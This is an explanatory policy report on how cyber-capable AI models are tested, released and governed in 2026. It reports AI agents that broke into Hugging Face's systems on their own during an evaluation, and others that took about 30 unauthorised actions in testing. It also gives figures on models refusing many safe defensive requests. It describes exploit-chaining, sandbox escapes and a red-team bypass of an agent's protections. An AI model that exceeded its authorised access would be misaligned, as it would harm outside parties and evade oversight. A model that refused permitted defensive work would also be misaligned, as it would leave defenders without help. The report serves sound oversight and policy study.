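# How AI developers, governments and civil society manage the release of cyber-capable AI models

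## Cyber-capable models and who has a say in their release

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit weaknesses in software well enough to help serious attackers or defenders. The House Republican Policy Committee describes systems that identify previously unknown weaknesses, write working attack code and carry out complex operations with little human input. The models that do this best are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that made the subject urgent in April 2026, is a general-purpose model whose coding skills include exploiting weaknesses in software.

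A developer that has trained a cyber-capable model must decide who may use it and when. Governments, maintainers of the affected software and outside evaluators all want a say in that decision. In the United States, they have mostly had to get a say by agreement with the developer.

### From a flaw to an attack

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a software vulnerability as a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to compromise the security of a computer system. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process of turning a vulnerability into an attack into steps, using a real flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The first step is analysis, which in this case explains that one PHP function handles errors badly and can therefore write data outside its proper area of memory. The second is a proof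 of concept, a small input that shows the flaw is real by making PHP crash under a memory-checking tool. The third is an exploit, which uses the flaw for an attacker's purposes. The public exploit for this flaw opens a remote shell, a command line through which a stranger can run programs on the server.

AI models learned to trigger software flaws before they learned to exploit them. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case on the standard set-up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports these figures. Anthropic ran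 the test on its own models, and the researchers who created ExploitBench then verified the results from the transcripts.

One exploit seldom gets an attacker far, because modern software has layers of defence. A browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain damage. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini as saying that Mythos Preview gets past such defences by combining three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities, each of little use alone. Anthropic says the model once combined four into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Cheng and colleagues say that the model's ability to both make the pieces and assemble them worried them most in internal testing.

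An attack on an organisation is longer still. The attacker must survey the network, get in, and move from machine to machine towards whatever is worth stealing or destroying. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a 32-step simulation of such an attack, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

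This is better evidence than a developer's own figures because a government body ran the test. But the target was easy, since nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

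In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That changed in July. Saebo and colleagues describe how, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's internal agents compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative.

### One request, two uses

Suppose someone gives a model the PHP source code and a description of the flaw, and asks for the smallest input that triggers it. A maintainer needs that input to confirm the bug and later to check that the repair works, while an attacker needs it as the starting point for an exploit. Both would type the same request and need the same answer. This is the dual-use problem in cybersecurity, and a rule based only on the wording of a request cannot solve it.

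Some answers help an attacker more than others, and Saebo and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They asked three security experts to rate proofs of concept from 1 (shows only that the flaw is reachable) to 4 (achieves the unauthorised result, or very nearly). They then had two models attempt exploits with and without the proof of concept. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded in 15 of 27 cases without a level-4 proof and in 26 with one. With a level-3 proof, its successes rose from 14 of 24 to 17. So some proofs of concept are already most of an exploit. But the experts found them hard to sort. Any two experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on whether a case was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

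If specialists disagree that often, models are unlikely to separate risky requests from safe ones reliably, and the benchmark's results support this. Of seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, rarely refused anything and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. The tasks use known flaws, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well the models can find new ones. Hugging Face had the same problem with refusals in July, when frontier models would not help with critical defensive work during its response to the break-in. The company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

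Saebo and colleagues count every request for an exploit as risky, which is stricter than actual practice. Anthropic expects the organisations it has approved for Mythos Preview to use it for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The right answer to a request can therefore depend on who is asking, which a developer has to check.

Timing matters as well. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that an attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and strike, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. Their mathematical model treats this as a race in rounds. In each round either side may attempt one step, and the strength of its AI model sets the chance of success. Once the attacker has a working exploit, each use of it does damage

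$$d\,(1-c), \qquad c=\min(1,\ \rho\,\Delta t),$$

where $d$ is the damage when nobody has the repair, $c$ the share of users who have installed it, $\rho$ the share who install it per round, and $\Delta t$ the number of rounds since it shipped. If a tenth of users update each round, an exploit still does half its full damage five rounds after the repair is out. Shipping the repair also gives the attacker a shortcut, because comparing the old program with the new one often reveals the flaw. That comparison used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, according to the research that Landolt and colleagues cite.

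In this model, giving both sides the same stronger AI does not help the defender and can make things worse. Defenders benefit when they have the new AI while attackers have only the previous generation. This result depends on some generous assumptions. A panel of language models estimated the capabilities, and the game includes only one developer, so no competitor can end the defenders' advantage by releasing an equal model. In reality, a competitor did release one in 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 public soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Saebo and colleagues describe GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities as comparable to Mythos Preview's or marginally better.

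### The stages of release

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea to the researcher Irene Solaiman, who described a gradient from fully closed to fully open in which every point trades control against openness. Structured access, as Toby Shevlane calls it, is in the middle of that range. People use the model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. For cyber-capable models, the gradient reduces to five stages.

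| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | All use of the model, though not damage that it has already done outside |
| Outside testing | Government testers and independent evaluators | Their access, though not what they have learned |
| Restricted release | Approved organisations or people | Any account, though not the flaws and exploits its holder has already obtained |
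| General release | Any customer, through the developer's servers | Everyone's access; the developer can also tighten refusals |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing, because the copies go on working |

The first four stages are reversible because the developer still has the only copy of the model and can switch it off. After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if it turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested.

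Developers do not always move through the stages one at a time. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. A single model can also occupy two stages at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI released the model to paying customers in September but reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Withdrawing a model also does not stop other developers from releasing equally capable ones. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as strong as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. If that is roughly right, restricted release delays wide availability, and its value depends on how much software people repair in the meantime.

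### What each party holds

The developer has the model and the records of how people use it, and can switch it off. It also runs the first tests, often months before anyone outside knows the model exists.

The US government has classified knowledge of what attackers can do, and some legal powers. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decide which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA uses a classified test to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a set threshold. It consults the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA can issue binding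 directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI developers. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The government's coercive powers come from older laws, under which prosecutors can charge people who use AI to break into computers and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the department temporarily imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June.

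A small centre in the Commerce Department, which has changed its name twice, handles the government's unclassified testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* records. Press reports in October 2026 said it had been renamed again, and its page on the website of its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirms the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change fits an executive order that, ExecutiveGov reports, tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI here refers to the centre throughout the period, because it did most of its 2026 work under that name.

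CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and examines their unreleased models. Financial Express lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as the companies it works with. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gave a similar account in October, also from unnamed officials. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

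Only the owners and maintainers of software can repair it, and many maintainers are volunteers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Anthropic said that the bug was 27 years old and that the maintainers had fixed it. Willison, an independent programmer, looked up the 25 March fix in the public code history and found that the lines around it were that old. Handling each such find takes someone an evening or more. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he now spent hours every day on good AI-written reports.

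Independent evaluators and public-interest groups can check claims and object to decisions. Academic groups built ExploitBench and *CyberDualEval*. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued in the Associated Press story that such judgements should be left to nonpartisan experts. None of these groups can delay a release, and until a model is released they see only what its developer chooses to show them.

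The developer knows most about the risk and decides when to take it, while much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as a hospital that runs old software, a maintainer with a full inbox, or a company whose servers an AI agent enters during somebody else's test. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents in training or testing that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. By his account, OpenAI told the Australian government of one breach 84 days after it happened. The count is his own and he has security services to sell, but he based it on the developers' disclosures, and outsiders have few other sources. Promises, tests, restricted access, audits and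 laws are all attempts to narrow the gap between developers, who know most about the risk, and the people it harms.

### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders (Willison).
- May: UK AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview has completed both of its simulated attacks (ARY News).
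- 2 June: President Trump signs the executive order on covered frontier models (Federal Register).
- June: the US government orders Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 withdrawn; Financial Express reports temporary export restrictions on the company.
- 16 June: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI later assesses (NIST).
- July: OpenAI's internal agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation (Saebo and colleagues).
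- 3 September: OpenAI begins the staged release of GPT-6 Astra (Axios).
- 29 September: AI companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports.
- 12 October: news reports say that three senior CAISI officials will move to the White House (CNA).
- 16 October: NIST, the NSA and CISA publish ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.
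- 8 November: the Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research (ABC News).
- 3 December: officials and Accord signatories set 31 December as the target for hiring external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

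## What developers have promised, and how well they have kept it

Since 2023, developers have made voluntary public promises about outside testing, information sharing and the release of their models. Some of these promises are easy to hold a company to, but others require so little that a company could hardly break them. Five accountability questions help to distinguish between the two kinds.

1. Is the promise specific? A company that promises to advance safety research keeps its word by doing almost any research at all.
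2. Is it dated? Without a deadline, a company can always reply that the work is still under way.
3. Can outsiders see whether the company kept it? A company guards its models in private, and from outside good security looks the same as none.
4. Does someone independent check? Otherwise the company decides what to publish, and it has an obvious reason to leave out the bad news.
5. Is it costly to break? If nothing happens to a company that goes back on its word, the promise lasts only as long as it is convenient. The cost can be a fine or a lost contract, but for most of these promises it is only embarrassment.

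These questions are close to a definition of accountability that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes from the scholar Mark Bovens. The definition requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, that a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Publishing more information satisfies only the first condition.

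### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities. They also promised to share information about such capabilities with governments and each other, to protect their unreleased model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

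The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so that the commitments also covered companies with less advanced models. But the wording was often vague (companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, for example), and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

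Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each. Two of the researchers scored the companies separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

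The results are worse on the indicators that matter most here. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because each had an agreement that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to its models. They were also the only two to show that their testing covered every risk the commitment listed. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outside reports of flaws, and 11 scored zero for protecting model weights. The average for weight security was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 of 16 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

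These scores are better evidence of what companies disclosed than of how they behaved. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies themselves had published, so a zero means they found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but, for good security reasons, not say so publicly. The scoring was also generous in places, because a company got the point for a helpful step even if another of its actions contradicted it. The scores also don't show whether a company would have done the same without the promise.

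The evidence stops at the end of 2024. The finding on government access is now out of date because Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since joined the companies that work with CAISI, the institute's successor.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a promise that is much easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records that they committed to produce safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. It usually names capability thresholds and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them.

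*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found published frameworks from 12 signatories and none from six others: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The promise to publish a framework carried no penalty, so the six companies faced little consequence for breaking it beyond appearing on such lists.

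A company could also keep the Seoul promise by publishing a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who is in charge. The table shows the frameworks' scores beside those for the White House commitments.

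| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| All companies scored | 53% (mean of 16) | 18% (median of 12) |

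The framework scores are lower partly because the criteria are stricter, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their safety practices. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

Developers' promises vary in how firmly they are worded. Some are firm. Microsoft commits to re-testing its models at least every six months, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, commits to an external audit of its compliance every year. Others are conditional. OpenAI will work with third parties to test its safeguards, but only if it considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". Google DeepMind is "aiming" to inform governments when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability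 levels and poses a material risk to public safety. Meta brings in outside experts "where relevant". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each decide whether their own conditions are met, so an outsider could not show that they had broken these promises.

Some of the gaps in these commitments have a reasonable defence. The companies are writing rules for capabilities that do not exist yet, and a rule that is too rigid may turn out to require the wrong thing. But this does not explain why no company in the sample promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, since a company can promise that without forecasting future capabilities.

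Developers do not always keep clear promises either. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model's capabilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published that August, left those thresholds out.

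The study has important limits. The researchers took the frameworks at face value and checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well even if it set its threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

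### What OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels require

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

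OpenAI has promised not to release a model it rates High until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates Critical, the promise also covers development. Safeguards during development matter because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

The levels are fairly specific, but "sufficiently" is not, so a lot depends on who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership. Stelling and colleagues gave this group one of the highest marks in their study, but noted that the leadership can decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI commits to publish the main factors behind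 its decisions for major deployments, but the researchers found no commitment to alert anyone when a model reaches Critical.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first acknowledge publicly that it is doing so. Anthropic included a similar clause in its policy because of pressure from competitors, and that pressure later led it to give up its best-known promise.

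### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training if its models outran its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

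The old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

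Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models arrived before the results did. Second, Anthropic said that governments had been slow to act and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone. A report from the research institute RAND describes the highest of its security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

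A collective action problem underlies all of these. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made the same argument to TIME, saying it made no sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead.

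In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its safety aims, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses weaker wording for harder promises. Under it, Anthropic "will publish" Risk Reports, "will work toward" regular outside review of them, and "will strive" to advance the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry.

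Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to research has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own measures fall short of theirs. If competitors continue development without adequate safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic is worried about, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

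Anthropic's commitment to outside review is just as conditional. It must commission a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, can each decide that a report meets the second condition. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review on its own initiative. Reviewers could publish their criticisms as long as they protected confidential information. This freedom is an improvement on the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, but it helps only if a review takes place.

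Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, which gave them less reason to trust the promises that replaced it. Williams and Freund report this complaint and add their own. They argue that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable danger and justifies going ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies may cite Anthropic as a reason to weaken their own pledges, without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

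Even so, the two researchers became more positive about the new version as they studied it. Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they doubt that it would ever have paused. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. This seems right, but it supports having someone else judge the threshold as much as it supports dropping the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

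To Anthropic's credit, outsiders can follow its policy changes, because it posts each version online with the changes marked. In July 2026, for instance, it stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. Stelling and colleagues complained that other companies had weakened their frameworks without recording the changes or giving reasons for them.

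The change mattered less for cyber-capable models than the headlines suggested, because the policy never had a formal cyber threshold. Earlier versions mentioned cyber operations only as a capability that Anthropic was still assessing, and version 3.0 dropped those references. The current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. So when Anthropic decided six weeks later not to release Mythos Preview to the public, no cyber threshold in its policy required that decision.

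### The promises in the Glasswing announcement

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders under Project Glasswing and made new promises as part of the programme. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), is a good test for the five questions because some of its promises are already due. The table covers the main promises.

| Promise | Specific? | Dated? | Visible to outsiders? | Independently checked? | Outcome |
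|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on lessons learned and flaws fixed | Partly | Yes, within 90 days (by 6 July) | Yes | The date, by anyone; the figures, only in part | Met on 22 May |
| Produce recommendations with leading security organisations | Only a list of possible topics | No | Yes, once published | No provision for it | Not part of the May report |
| Reveal details of unrepaired flaws once a fix exists | Yes | Tied to each repair | Yes | Anyone can check the text | Depends on each repair |
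| Provide up to $100 million in usage credits | A maximum, with no minimum | No | No | No provision for it | No spending figure in the May report |
| Let security professionals apply for exemptions from new safeguards | Partly | No | Yes | Applicants can tell whether it exists | Met by 22 May; expanded on 6 October |

Breaking any of these promises would have harmed Anthropic's reputation somewhat but had no other consequence. The announcement contains no penalty, and no outside body is responsible for enforcing it.

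The promise to report within 90 days is the clearest of the five, and Anthropic kept it with 45 days to spare. In the May report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, that they had repaired 75 of them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic would probably have left these facts out if it were writing only to impress, so their inclusion makes the report somewhat more credible.

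Outsiders cannot confirm much of what Anthropic has reported. Anthropic said that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but it gave totals and examples rather than a list, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason, but readers still have to take the total on trust. The open-source figures are somewhat better supported. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. However, Anthropic worked with these firms and published the results itself.

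The joint recommendations are harder to judge because Anthropic set no deadline for them and said only that they would "potentially" cover seven subjects, from disclosure of flaws to automated repairs. The May report includes advice to software developers and network defenders, but that advice is Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's promise about unrepaired flaws shows how a developer can keep details secret but let others check them later. For many of the flaws it could not yet describe, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly those words by 7 April. If Anthropic never releases them, the unexplained hash remains public. The hash does not prove that a flaw was serious,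 but it stops Anthropic from inventing or exaggerating its discoveries afterwards.

Anthropic said it had already donated $4 million to open-source security and named the recipients, who could dispute the claim if it were false. But it promised only "up to" $100 million in credits for its own product, so it could provide far less and still keep that promise. Anthropic also promised that its partners would share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able", which commits the partners to very little and Anthropic to nothing.

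Anthropic made no firm promise about how long the restrictions would last. It said it did "not plan" to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. In May it added that no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards, and that it hoped to have them "in the near future". It did not say what test the safeguards would have to pass, or who outside the company would confirm that they had passed.

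## Testing by the US government before release

CAISI is the obvious outside body in the United States to check a developer's claims before a release, and it has had agreements to examine unreleased models since 2024. The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second testing process, centered on a classified test and the NSA. Developers can decline to take part in either, and the government has published no rule for what happens if a test goes badly.

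### How a test works

Before CAISI tests a company's models, it signs an agreement with the company. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that the institute would have access to "major new models" before and after their public release and would suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that these agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. A company that stopped sharing its models would be embarrassed, but the government could not enforce the agreement in court.

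CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the renegotiated versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not list the changed terms or make clear whether the companies' obligations to the government have grown or shrunk since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

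The developer then gives CAISI access to the model. NIST says that this is frequently a version with reduced safeguards, or none, though that does not show that the agreements require developers to provide one. Most of the closed models on the *CyberDualEval* benchmark refused every risky request, so a tester who used only such versions would learn very little about hacking ability. The government needs to know what the model can do without refusals, because attackers may find a way round them or steal the model's weights. Finding out how well the safeguards work requires a separate test, in which someone attacks the model in the form that customers will get.

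Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. OpenAI says CAISI has evaluated its models in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other areas relevant to national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This presumably lets testers use what the intelligence agencies know about real attacks, but it makes the results harder to share with people without security clearance, possibly including many of the developer's engineers.

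CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total appears to combine evaluations from before and after release, and NIST did not name the models. It is good evidence that CAISI did a lot of testing, but it does not show that CAISI tested any particular model early enough to influence its release.

CAISI then reports back to the developer. The best-documented example is from July 2025, when CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent (attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses), an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. The testers found two new security flaws and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's own post.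 CyberScoop also reported the two flaws, but relied on OpenAI's account. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents such work as a way to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers.

OpenAI had strong reasons to act on this result, because the flaws put its own customers at risk and engineers could fix them quickly. It would be much harder to act on a finding that a model is too good at hacking. The developer might have to hold back a product it had spent heavily to build, and the agreements are weakest in that case.

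The public learns the least about the results of this testing. CAISI used to publish reports on some of the models it reviewed, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause them while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report for this, which was based on unnamed sources and identified the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. NIST still reported CAISI's later assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but the public has most to gain from reports on American models that are about to be released.

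### CAISI's money, staff and legal standing

CAISI does all this on $10 million a year. A cyber evaluation needs specialists who can tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible. It also needs a lot of computing power, because testers have to run a model through long tasks many times to learn how often it succeeds. UK AISI, which has a far larger budget, gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a single simulated attack. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and each may produce several models a year.

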